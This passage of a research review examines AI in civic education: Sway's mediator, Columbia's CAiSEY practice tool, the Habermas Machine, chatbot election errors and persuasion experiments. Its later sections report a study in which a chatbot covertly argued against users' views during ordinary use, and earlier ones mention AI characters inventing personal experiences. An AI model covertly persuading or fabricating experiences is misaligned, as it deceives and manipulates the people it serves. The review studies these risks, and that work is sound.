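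In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared his chatbot with human persuaders, who were paid a bonus for succeeding, and with a plain list of the same arguments. All three moved people about 10 percentage points closer to the middle, with no significant differences between them. People enjoyed the chatbot most and felt that it had addressed their concerns. Those who said they had learned something new were more likely to change their minds, but enjoyment didn't predict who did. When participants could share a dollar with somebody from the other side, none of the three methods made them more generous.

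A school could hand out the list of arguments at almost no cost. It would also need to ask why students should move to the middle, since the middle Walter used was just current American policy in one experiment and half agreement in the other. With different instructions, the same chatbot could move students towards a party's position, as larger persuasion experiments have shown.

### Do people understand the other side any better?

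Most of these researchers asked people whether they understood their opponents. Such answers are a weak guide to actual understanding, just as students' guesses were a weak guide to what they had learned from AI. Someone who has just had a pleasant conversation with an articulate chatbot may feel that she understands gun owners without being able to give one reason a gun owner would oppose a waiting period.

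*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a study in which 500 Americans talked for ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that answered as a typical member of the other party. Their task was to find out how that party thinks about environmental policy. Before and after the conversation, they estimated the other party's attitudes on six questions. Their estimates became more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, or 0.46 standard deviations. Democrats, who had been further off at the start, improved by 0.71 standard deviations and Republicans by 0.22. People whose estimates became more accurate also tended to feel warmer towards the other party afterwards.

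This is the best evidence that talking with an AI can correct people's mistaken beliefs about their opponents, though it concerns what opponents think more than why they think it. The correction also depends on the chatbot representing opponents accurately. Models that speak for a group don't always do this, as Sourati and colleagues warned.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can influence what people think their political opponents believe. After a few messages from a chatbot playing an opponent who agreed with them, people placed the other party's position 11 points closer to their own on a 100-point scale. Their new estimate may have been more accurate, because Americans tend to exaggerate how extreme their opponents are. But the chatbot was instructed to agree, regardless of what most members of that party think. A chatbot that always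 played an angry extremist could presumably make students think their opponents are more extreme than they are. Two classmates who disagree don't have this problem, even if an AI helps them talk, because each can correct what the other gets wrong about their views.

Gamba's experiment came closest to testing whether people can explain the other side's reasons, because students had to know those reasons well to convince judges that they held a view they rejected. The students who convinced the judges didn't warm towards their opponents, or change their opinions, reliably more than those who failed. If understanding is separate from warmth and agreement, as this suggests, a chatbot could make students feel friendlier towards people they disagree with without teaching them anything about those people. Schools could check by asking students to write the best case against their own view, then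 asking people who hold the opposing view whether they recognise it. Nobody has yet tried this with students who practised on a chatbot.

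## Can AI improve discussion between students?

Students who disagree can practise discussion with each other as well as with a chatbot. Several projects add AI to conversations between students or use it to prepare students for them. The best documented is Sway, a chat platform created by Cullen and DiBella.

### How a Sway conversation works

An instructor gives the platform three statements, and students mark how strongly they agree with each one. The software compares their answers and tries to pair students so that they disagree as much as possible. In Heterodox Academy's podcast interview *Can This AI Tool Save Campus Dialogue?* (2025), Cullen says that 95 percent of chats are between students who disagree. Cullen and DiBella explain that if the platform has to pair two students who agree, it picks one at random to play devil's advocate with the AI's help.

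The two students exchange text messages, either live or in their own time. Cullen prefers pairs to groups because people find it harder to change their minds in front of an audience. Neither student can make progress until the other replies, so a quiet student can't leave the talking to the other. The platform also blocks copying and pasting to keep students from sending each other a chatbot's arguments. Students could still retype them, but Cullen says he has seen no sign of it.

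An AI called Guide takes part in every chat. If a student writes that the town needs more police because crime is rising, Guide might ask which figures she has in mind, or whether more officers would have prevented those crimes. It also supplies facts when the students disagree about them and tries to calm heated exchanges, but it doesn't argue for either side.

When the software flags what a student types as unconstructive, it suggests a more respectful version meant to keep her point. She can dismiss the suggestion, but then Guide joins the conversation. The platform blocks slurs, personal attacks and insults outright.

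After the chat, each student takes a short quiz on the discussion. The instructor sees the quiz scores and an anonymised report on how opinions changed and which themes came up, but can't read the conversations or look up what a particular student thinks.

Dan Stone, an economist at Bowdoin College in Maine, tried Sway with a class of 22. Jones reports in *Professor Dan Stone Encourages Healthy Disagreement at Bowdoin* that 60 percent of the students rated it "good" or "awesome" and 91 percent felt comfortable sharing their real views. When Stone used it in another course, 90 percent of students gave their chat one of the top two ratings.

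### What the developers' figures show

Heterodox Academy, which helped develop Sway, reports in its leaflet *Sway* that more than 11,000 students at over 100 institutions have used the tool. The leaflet's main evidence is more than 10,000 pairs of ratings, each showing how a student rated a statement before and after a chat. Of the students who began at either end of the scale, 56 percent ended with a more moderate view. On the most divisive topics, such as abortion and immigration, 51.5 percent did.

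The leaflet has no comparison group of students who answered twice without a conversation in between. Some of those students would also have given more moderate answers the second time, because people's answers vary a little from day to day and someone at the end of a scale can only move one way.

Suppose 200 students rate the statement that 16-year-olds should have the vote, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Half of them really belong at 7, but on any given day a quarter of these tick 6. The other half really belong at 6, but a quarter of them tick 7 and a quarter tick 5. On the first day, 75 of the firm supporters and 25 of the milder ones tick 7. A week later, without any discussion, about 56 of the 75 and 6 of the 25 tick 7 again. The other 38 of these 100 students seem to have become more moderate, though nobody has changed their mind. Statisticians call this regression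 to the mean.

The total number of extreme answers is a better measure. While 38 students drift away from the top of the scale, another 38 drift to it, so the total stays at 100. On Sway, the share of students with extreme views fell by 23 percent. If this is a relative fall, for every 100 students who began at an extreme, 56 left and about 33 others arrived (100 − 56 + 33 = 77). The net fall is less than half the headline figure of 56 percent, but random drift alone would not normally produce it.

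Even the 23 percent may be too high, because Sway uses students' first answers to set up the chats. If it also uses them to choose which of the three statements a pair discusses, a student who wavers between 5 and 7 on gun control is more likely to be given that topic on a day when she ticks 7. Her next answer will then tend to be milder whatever her partner says. Heterodox Academy also reports that students' opinions move about 1.5 points closer together on a 7-point scale, but this figure has the same problem, because the software paired students whose first answers were far apart. Out of politeness, a student may also avoid ticking "strongly disagree" minutes after a friendly talk with someone who strongly agrees.

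A fair test of whether conversation moderates opinions would include people who spend the same time talking about something else. The Social Science Research Council summarises two such experiments, in which 1,035 American adults chatted with an AI about either a divisive subject, such as gun regulation, or a non-political one. Those who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than those who had a non-political chat. Conversation can therefore moderate opinions beyond any change that would have happened anyway, at least when a chatbot offers counterarguments.

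### Moderate opinions and good reasoning

Even if conversation caused all of the moderation, that wouldn't show that students reason better. In their early studies, the developers had people discuss whether the Democrats had stolen the 2020 American election. Someone who went from certain to only fairly sure that they hadn't would count as having moderated, although the evidence supported her first view.

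*Columbia tries using AI to cool off student tensions* (Field, 2025), an article on the technology site The Verge, quotes DiBella as saying that close to half of students report changing their mind about something. He doesn't treat this alone as success, because they may have moved "in the direction of falsity rather than the direction of truth".

The quiz is a more relevant measure because it tests whether a student followed her partner's reasons. Heterodox Academy says only that instructors receive the results, and its leaflet gives no scores. Answering multiple-choice questions is also easier than stating the opposing case in words its supporters would accept.

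Cullen has measured reasoning directly before. At Princeton he taught a small seminar on argument maps, which are diagrams of how claims support or undermine one another. He and his colleagues then tested the students on logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test, which the course hadn't covered. In Heterodox Academy's interview he says that they improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group, enough to lift an average student above about 76 percent of that group. The same test would be a good way to evaluate Sway, though a few half-hour chats are unlikely to help as much as the Princeton students' semester of extremely hard work.

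Skills that students practise in text chats may also not carry over to other settings. One commenter on Cullen and DiBella's article objected that texting shields students from everything that makes face-to-face disagreement hard. Cullen replied that much of students' lives and future work takes place in text, and that he planned to test whether the skills transfer. Another commenter, Noah Gordon, doubted that a lack of skill was the obstacle, since people who can disagree constructively may still avoid the subject.

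Teachers' reports can't settle whether Sway itself improves discussion, because teachers rarely use it alone. *Now I Want to Listen More*, a paper by instructors who used Sway in gender courses, reports that it fostered curiosity and humility when combined with other dialogue exercises.

### Is Guide neutral?

The developers have better evidence on neutrality. More than 600 Americans with varied political views read real Sway transcripts on several topics and saw no lean in either direction. The researchers also deliberately introduced bias to check that the readers were paying attention, and the readers noticed it. In a survey of more than 3,500 students, 87 percent agreed that Guide treated both sides with equal respect, and 3 percent disagreed.

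This shows that Guide doesn't visibly favour the left or the right, but readers would probably miss a relevant fact it left out if they didn't already know it. The test also doesn't address Lin's worry about disputes with only one reasonable side. Sway leaves that problem to the instructor, who chooses the statements.

### Experiments with a comparison group

*AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) reports a controlled trial of a tool similar to Sway's rewording feature, though the participants were discussing gun control outside a classroom. The researchers paired people anonymously online and, in some pairs, gave one partner suggestions from a language model. Every other turn, the model offered that person three alternatives to their message: one that restated what the partner had said, one that acknowledged the partner's view, and one that was more polite.

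People used the AI's suggestions about two-thirds of the time, and their partners rated the conversations higher and felt better understood, according to the magazine Nautilus. The Decoder's *Chatbots can improve online political debate* reports that political opinions didn't change. Sway's figures show opinions changing a good deal, but unlike this trial, they have no comparison group. Guide's questions may change opinions in a way that rewording doesn't, or much of the change on Sway might have happened anyway.

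Other experiments added AI to group discussions. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five discussed for ten minutes whether to use AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot in some groups added an argument that nobody had made. Discussions with the bot covered a wider range of arguments, even when the researchers labelled it as an AI. This is the largest study of AI in small-group discussion covered here, but a ten-minute chat among strangers is very different from a seminar.

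In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students spent four days in nine online discussion threads, some of which included AI participants. The share of students who got no reply was 63 percent in threads without AI, 27 percent in threads with ordinary AI participants, and 21 percent in threads where the AI participants played invented characters. Some of this difference probably came from the AI itself replying to students. More interestingly, students' own posts were more varied in the threads with AI. Their average similarity (higher means more alike) was about 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the threads without AI.

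In the essay experiments, by contrast, AI made people's arguments more alike. There AI supplied the words, whereas here students wrote their own posts and the AI gave them something to respond to. The AI's own ideas were narrow. When Chakraborty and colleagues simulated Reddit discussions, comments by ordinary AI agents had an average similarity of 0.541, compared with 0.225 for real users' comments.

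Nine threads is a small sample. Posts in the same thread influence one another, so one lively thread could shift the average. The characters also raise a question of honesty, because they often shared invented personal experiences that a student might take to heart.

The design of AI help seems to matter in groups too. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports on 711 Americans who discussed controversial subjects in three-minute rounds of group chat. AI suggestions could make people less likely to sort themselves into like-minded groups, but the effect depended on the kind of suggestion.

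### Practising before class at Columbia

The strongest evidence that practice with AI changes what students do in a real classroom comes from a study at Columbia Business School, *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2026). It covered 759 MBA students in ten sections of a required strategy course in autumn 2025. Students read a business case before each class and then discussed it in a section of about 75.

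Students could prepare with CAiSEY, a voice AI that the school had developed. Each student chose a position on a question, such as whether a publicly owned firm must consider sustainability, and defended it aloud while CAiSEY argued the opposite. Afterwards the student wrote a reflection and received automatic feedback.

The researchers randomly assigned each student two of ten class sessions and allowed them to use CAiSEY only before those two. Everyone got the same number of turns, and only the timing differed. By session 8, for example, some students had finished both turns while others were still waiting for one. Because the groups were random, talkative students should have been spread evenly between them, and both groups were discussing the same case in the same rooms. If the students who had finished spoke more, practice is the most likely reason. The analysis also compared each student's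 participation at different points in the term, which removes lasting differences such as shyness. Teaching assistants, who didn't know who had used CAiSEY, counted how often each student volunteered to speak.

Students volunteered 0.73 times per session on average. Preparing for a class with CAiSEY made no detectable difference to how often they spoke in it. After a first conversation of at least ten minutes, students spoke a little less in the next session. After a second such conversation, they spoke more in all later sessions, by 0.227 contributions per session. This is about 31 percent of the average, or one extra contribution every four or five classes.

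The 31 percent is what the second use added to the effect of the first. The first use had a slightly negative effect (−0.059), which could be due to chance. Together the two effects come to 0.168, or about 23 percent of the average, which is a better estimate of the effect of two uses compared with none.

Both percentages apply to students who talked for at least ten minutes because of the assignment. Among all students given a second turn, however long they talked, the gain was 0.112, or 15 percent. About half of the assigned students reached ten minutes, so if the whole effect came from that half, it was about twice as large for them (0.112 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.22). This assumes that shorter conversations and reminder emails had no effect. When Wang and colleagues counted conversations of at least four minutes instead of ten, the estimate fell to 0.122. The main estimate is imprecise, with a plausible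 range of about 0.04 to 0.42.

Students who used CAiSEY later in the term were a little more comfortable speaking up at the end, by about a tenth of a standard deviation for each use. They also felt they had learned more, but students are poor judges of their own learning. Their focus and motivation didn't change. This fits the hope that practising in private makes nervous students more willing to speak, though these students practised business arguments, not unpopular opinions about race or religion.

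Class time is limited, so one student's extra remark may replace a classmate's. At 0.73 contributions each, 75 students already volunteer about 55 remarks per session. CAiSEY may have had more effect on who spoke than on how much was said, which would still be useful if quieter students were the ones who spoke up. A count of remarks also doesn't measure their quality.

The result may also not apply to a class of 14-year-olds, because these students were adults with work experience in a course built around discussion. The analysis of first and second uses covered only 504 of the 759 students, partly because two sections hadn't recorded who spoke voluntarily. Everyone used CAiSEY, so at the end of the term Wang and colleagues couldn't compare its users with students who had never tried it. They also had no group that practised with another person, although earlier research suggests that rehearsing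 with a classmate helps too.

Schools that want to use such a tool for political discussions should also consider who can see what students say. Instructors can read full CAiSEY transcripts and see which side each student chose, according to Columbia University's *AI: Community of Practice*. That matters little for a case about corporate strategy, but a student practising an argument about deportation might hold back.

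Sway's developers could copy the Columbia design. If a randomly chosen half of a class chatted this week and the other half chatted next week, the instructor could ask everyone for their opinions in between. The waiting half's answers would show how far opinions drift without a chat.

### Coach, mediator or conversation partner

The Constructive Dialogue Institute, an American organisation that trains colleges in dialogue, sorts these tools by the role the AI plays. In *Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills to College Students?*, Carlson (2026) distinguishes between AI as a coach that gives a student practice and feedback, as a mediator between people who disagree, and as a conversation partner that plays the opponent. Carlson concludes that the more tightly designers constrain the AI's role, the stronger the evidence is and the easier the risks are to manage.

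*AI on Campus Is a Risk* (Constructive Dialogue Institute, 2026) concludes that coaching has the strongest evidence and the lowest risk. The institute cites gains ranging from empathetic communication to academic achievement. One study it relies on appears to be the Turkish mathematics trial, which supports careful design but provides little evidence about teaching people to listen.

*FaciliTrain* (2026) describes an unusual coach that trains people who lead discussions. The user speaks with a simulated group, practises five techniques from research on dialogue between social groups, and then gets feedback. The coach's developers doubt that communities will hand face-to-face dialogue over to AI, and each person they train can lead many conversations. Training facilitators would also partly address the fear that tools like Sway will replace them.

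The institute considers mediation promising but moderately risky. In a study of nearly 6,000 people, AI mediation almost doubled how often groups reached unanimous agreement. Unanimity is a reasonable goal for citizens who must make a joint decision, but a class often learns more from working out why it disagrees. Sway is mainly a mediator, though its rewording feature is a form of coaching, and DiBella says it doesn't aim for consensus.

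The institute rates AI conversation partners as the riskiest use of AI, because AI can shift people's political preferences in a short exchange and may reduce opponents to stereotypes. They also have the weakest evidence of benefit. In research on negotiation training, practicing against an AI did not improve people's skills without structured feedback between rounds.

CAiSEY is a conversation partner, and the gain at Columbia suggests this judgement is a little harsh. But the result also fits the negotiation research, since students using CAiSEY got feedback and wrote a reflection after each conversation. Persuasion is a more serious worry for public questions, where a student may face a very articulate opponent before she has worked out her own view. A teacher could reduce the risk by having students write down their reasons first and talk to a classmate afterwards.

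### Policing tone

Critics also question the standards that AI enforces in discussions. Carstens and Friess (2024) review tools for online debate in *AI Within Online Discussions* and argue that developers reduce good discussion to formal argument and polite wording because software can detect these most easily. Programs that look for arguments often discard stories, questions and simple expressions of agreement. Carstens and Friess expect this to exclude minority voices and favour people with more education.

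Suppose a class is discussing deportation, and one student describes the morning when officers took her uncle away, while a classmate lists three reasons for stricter enforcement. Software that looks for claims backed by reasons would find an argument only in the classmate's contribution, though everyone may remember the first student's story. If software softens "This policy is racist, and you know it" to "This policy may affect some groups differently", it removes a serious accusation along with the rudeness.

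These critics wrote about earlier, mostly simpler tools. A current language model can recognise that a story is relevant to a question, and students using Sway may dismiss a suggested rewording. The software flagged fewer than 0.4 percent of more than 250,000 messages, so it rarely interferes directly. But that low average would hide a problem if most of the flags fell on students who write in a particular dialect or argue more bluntly at home. The test with 600 Americans was for political bias, not this problem. Sway's developers could check for it by comparing how often the software flags students from different backgrounds.

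As with essays, AI rewording may also help less articulate students be heard, as long as they recognise the new wording as their own.

Schoolhouse Dialogues, from a non-profit that Khan founded, pairs high school students who hold opposing views and has them rate each other's civility. Field reports that Columbia could use these ratings in admissions. Applicants who know this have a good reason to be pleasant and avoid saying anything sharp.

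### Quiet campuses

By September 2025, people at Columbia's Teachers College were testing Sway as a possible tool for teaching conflict resolution. Over the previous two years, Columbia had expelled pro-Palestinian protesters and called in the police. In a $200 million settlement with the Trump administration, it had agreed to strict rules against disruptive protests and to work with outside organisations on "constructive dialogue". Joseph Howley, a classicist there, told Field that universities were treating dissent as a problem to solve instead of a value to cherish. Another Columbia source feared that Sway would make people feel better while ignoring politics and power.

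DiBella replied that Sway is meant to make students more open to the other side's arguments and less hateful, not to change their opinions. He also said that students become less confident in their views, and that the developers want opinions to be "more malleable". That is good for an overconfident student, but a protester might hear it as confirming her suspicions. The American intelligence community's funding of DiBella's research post could add to them, though he says that the work is unclassified and that any data they share is public and anonymised.

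Cullen argues in his defence that students already keep quiet, and for good reasons. Some tell him that their parents advised them to stay silent about controversial topics at university. In a 2025 reply to commenters, he cited the detention of Mahmoud Khalil, a pro-Palestinian activist from Columbia, as a sign that the risks of speaking openly were growing. Private chats that instructors can't read give students somewhere to talk despite those risks.

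These replies are stronger against the charge that Sway steers opinions than against the charge about power. Two students who disagree about Columbia's investments can come to understand each other, but the trustees will still decide without hearing from either. On a campus where students can also protest, Sway gives them one more way to argue. If a university introduces Sway while tightening its rules on protest, critics have reason to suspect that the university mainly wants calm, whatever the developers intend.

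## Do classroom habits carry over into civic life?

Students who argue more politely on Sway, or speak up more often after practising with an AI, have changed how they behave in a course. This benefits democracy only if they keep these habits after the course and use them when they judge a campaign's claims, hear out a neighbour or vote. Researchers had studied the link between classroom habits and civic life for decades before students had chatbots, mostly by comparing classrooms where teachers encourage open discussion with those where they don't.

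### Open classrooms and civic knowledge

Much of the evidence comes from the International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), a cooperative of research institutes that runs international school tests. *Civic Knowledge, Beliefs about Democratic Institutions, and Civic Engagement among 14-year-Olds* (Torney-Purta, 2001) describes its 1999 test of about 90,000 students, most of them 14, in 28 countries. The students answered 38 questions with right answers, such as why democracies have more than one political party, and many others about their attitudes and plans. IEA also asked how open their classrooms were, for example whether they felt free to disagree with their teachers.

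*Voice in the Classroom* (Campbell, 2005) used the American students' answers, which came from one ninth-grade class in each of 124 schools. In the version Campbell published in 2008, students in more open classrooms knew more about civics, valued political disagreement more and were more likely to intend to become informed voters, even after he allowed for many differences between students, classes, schools and districts. An open classroom also seemed to make up for part of the disadvantage of students from poorer families. Hess and McAvoy, who followed about 1,000 American high school students for *The Political Classroom*, also linked good discussion to political knowledge and interest.

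The link between open classrooms and political knowledge appears in many countries. *Associations Between Open Classroom Climate and Political Knowledge* (2026) pools four rounds of IEA's civic tests, covering 482,624 students in 54 countries. Across classes, the correlation between how open students found their class and how much the class knew about politics was 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was much weaker between individual students, and it varied a good deal between countries.

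All of these findings are correlations, and they have three weaknesses. One is that students reported what they planned to do, not what they did. In 1999, 80 percent of the 14-year-olds said they would probably or certainly vote as adults. Five years later, when the American students were about 19, fewer than half of American citizens aged 18 to 24 voted. IEA's *ICCS 2022 international report and results now available online* reports that the newest round, in 2022, tested about 82,000 students. About three quarters of them expected to vote, but only one in four thought they might join a party (IEA, 2023). Students with more civic knowledge were more likely to expect to vote but slightly less likely to expect to take an active part in politics.

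Cause and effect may also run the other way, because informed and confident students make it easier for a teacher to hold an open discussion. *The Reciprocal Link Between Civic Literacy and Open Classroom Climate* (2026) reports on 555 German students surveyed in grades 7, 8 and 9. Those who knew more about politics tended to find their classes more open later. An open climate was linked to greater knowledge the following year only between grades 8 and 9.

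A class can feel open because nobody in it disagrees. In *Open classroom in a closed society*, Efimova used IEA's Russian data and found that students in more patriotic and like-minded classes rated the climate as more open. Similarly, if students all bring the same chatbot's arguments to class, their discussion may feel open even though they have little to discuss.

### When researchers change the classroom

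A better test is to make some classes more open and leave others as they are. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2020) did this in *Does Deliberative Education Increase Civic Competence?*, with 1,283 students in 59 Swedish upper secondary classes. All the classes had seven lessons on human rights and democracy, with the same texts and dilemmas. In some classes, chosen at random, students argued about the dilemmas in small groups. In the others, they thought about the dilemmas alone, wrote down their thoughts and answered the teacher's questions.

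The students in the discussion classes found their classrooms more open. But afterwards they were no more interested in politics, committed to democratic values, or likely to discuss politics with people around them than the other students. On a seven-question test of political knowledge, they got 0.07 more answers right on average. About seven months later the gap was 0.3 answers, though this could still be due to chance, as the plausible range ran from 0.1 fewer to 0.7 more.

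Mikael Persson, who led the trial, had earlier followed Swedish students through their first year of upper secondary school without changing their lessons. In *Classroom Climate and Political Learning* (2015) he concluded that an open climate increases knowledge. Both results can be right, because seven lessons are very little compared with years in open classrooms, and the trial's comparison classes also had carefully prepared teaching. Still, the trial raised openness without clearly changing anything else, so the claim that open classrooms cause political interest or a readiness to vote rests on correlations. The evidence that they increase knowledge is somewhat stronger.

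Even when students learn more about civics, their attitudes may not change. Persson and colleagues describe an experiment by Donald Green and others in 59 American high school classrooms, where a longer course on constitutional principles taught students more about civil liberties but didn't increase their support for them. What students learn in civics can also fade. Campbell recounts how Richard Niemi and Jane Junn overturned a 30-year consensus in 1998 by showing that civics courses raised scores on a national test by about four percentage points. Jay Greene's re-analysis put the gain at two points and found it only among students who were taking the course at the time.

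If seven lessons designed to get students talking had so little lasting effect, a few half-hour chats on Sway are unlikely to change how students vote. Years of practice, with or without AI, might do more, but nobody has tested this in an experiment.

### Does schooling make people vote?

People with more schooling vote more. This is one of the oldest findings in political science, but researchers disagree about the cause. Schooling may teach people the skills and habits that lead them to vote, or children from well-off, politically interested families may both stay in school longer and vote more as adults.

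To separate these explanations, researchers look for cases where something other than the family affected how long people studied. Thomas Dee (2004) used regional differences in child labour laws and in access to nearby colleges, and concluded that schooling makes Americans more likely to vote. Adam Berinsky and Gabriel Lenz (2011) studied American men who went to college to avoid the Vietnam draft, and found no reliable sign that the extra education made them more active in politics. Karl-Oskar Lindgren, Sven Oskarsson and Persson (2019) studied a Swedish reform that lengthened some students' schooling. It had no significant effect on average turnout, but it narrowed the turnout gap between people from poorer and better-off families.

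Rachel Sondheimer and Donald Green (2010) followed up on experiments that had randomly given some American children a better start at school, such as smaller classes, and had raised the share who finished high school. They looked up the participants in public voting records and found that those given the better start had voted more.

These results don't settle the question, partly because the studies measured different kinds of schooling. A year of college may do little for a 20-year-old whose political habits have already formed, while finishing high school may do a lot for someone who would otherwise have dropped out. If so, AI in schools matters most for students at risk of dropping out. Optimists hope AI tutors will help these students, while pessimists expect chatbots to hurt them most.

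Norman Nie, Jane Junn and Kenneth Stehlik-Barry argued in *Education and Democratic Citizenship in America* (1996) that schooling increases political activity largely by giving people a higher place in society than their less educated contemporaries, which brings connections and influence. If they are right, AI that weakened everyone's reasoning equally would leave political activity much as it was, though citizens could become worse at judging what they vote for. AI that widened the gap between strong and weak students would change who takes part.

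### An AI that drafts common ground

Students leaving school today will find AI playing a growing part in civic life. One AI system, the Habermas Machine, drafts statements that people who disagree can accept. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate politics depends on reasoned discussion.

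Suppose five people disagree about lowering the voting age to 16. Each writes a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons. One language model then drafts, for example, 32 group statements. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to simulate an election.

The election favours compromise. Suppose five people are choosing among three drafts. Two prefer A to B and B to C, two prefer C to B and B to A, and one prefers B to A and A to C. Only one person puts B first, but B wins because three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C. The group then reads the leading drafts, ranks them and criticises the winner. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticism, and the group votes again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

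In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. They also found the AI's statements clearer and less biased, and groups were less divided afterwards. This study is almost certainly the source of the Constructive Dialogue Institute's figure that AI mediation nearly doubled how often groups agreed unanimously. The 56 percent preference is modest, and the AI's larger advantage is speed. It wrote in seconds what took human mediators several minutes, so it could in principle serve very large groups.

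Despite a common worry that such a system would drown out minorities, it gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers in the first round, and gave minorities somewhat more after the criticism. But it can represent people only if the second model predicts their preferences accurately. If those predictions are worse for people who write non-standard English, the simulated election miscounts their votes, and they have no way of finding out.

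Another objection is that the system looks for statements people will endorse, whether or not they are true. Five people who believe that crime is rising may all endorse a statement saying so when it is falling. Participants also read a summary instead of questioning one another, so they may reach agreement without understanding why anyone disagreed.

The Habermas Machine looks for common ground in the opinions people write. If all five citizens in a group have a chatbot write theirs, the machine will be working from AI prose, and the citizens' own reasons may never enter the process.

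### Asking a chatbot about an election

More people meet AI in politics by asking it questions. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, 21 percent of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Election questions are still a tiny share of what people ask. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that in late September, about 0.51 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for advice on how to vote. Both the survey and the usage figures can be true, because someone who asks about a ballot measure in one of 200 conversations counts toward the 21 percent, though only half a percent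 of their conversations concern the election.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

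At an error rate of 14 percent, a voter who asks three questions, for example about registration, identification and opening hours, has about a 36 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.86³), if the errors are independent. She needs the habit of checking answers with the election office, which schools can teach in one lesson. Skill at weighing arguments doesn't help her spot a wrong deadline, because nothing about it looks suspicious.

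### One persuasive conversation

Persuasion is a harder problem, because the citizen has to judge the arguments herself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated the policy again. The table shows how much further their agreement moved than that of people who chatted about a non-political topic.

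| Persuader | Shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to various human persuaders. AI was also better at raising money. Participants who could give away a £1 bonus gave Save the Children 21 pence more after talking to an AI, and 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser, than after a neutral chat.

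The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The number of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

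Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a campaign that talked to voters in the last week of an election would not need the effect to last.

### Eight weeks of quiet arguing

People in that experiment had agreed to discuss a policy, whereas Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, with web search and a voice mode, and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or household finances. The other participants used the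 same chatbot without instructions to argue. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert arguing moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a ballot measure on a payment of $1,500 a month, covert arguing would have shifted about 1 percent of voters and the open conversation 21 percent. The effect of covert arguing could easily be due to chance.

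The covert attempt did little partly because the chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Its remarks were also short, typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose earlier use offered more openings heard more of the arguments but weren't more persuaded. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

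The gap would be smaller if both effects had been measured after the same amount of time. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, while many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old. If the 21 points faded as quickly as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, only about 3 would be left some months later (21 × 1.9 ÷ 12.9). A company could also train its model to persuade, instead of relying on one added instruction.

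For adults, the experiment is fairly reassuring. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets is hard to influence politically, because politics seldom comes up and people notice if the chatbot keeps raising it. Students are less protected, because a teacher who has a class debate basic income with an AI creates the kind of long, focused conversation that moved opinion by 21 points in the experiment. If the AI takes a side, perhaps because a government or company wants it to, every student in the class hears that side's case. The risk is smaller if the AI argues against each student's own view, as CAiSEY does at Columbia, because then it doesn't push the whole class in one direction.

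### Can people learn to resist?

There is little direct evidence that education protects people from AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue beforehand and 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowledge may therefore help a little, but most of AI's advantage remained.

A short warning did better in two experiments with 3,208 people, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Just before a political conversation with an AI, Orchinik and Rand told some Americans that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by about half. Telling people which side the AI would argue had no detectable additional effect. People's general trust in AI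 didn't fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made them wary of the conversation but not of AI in general.

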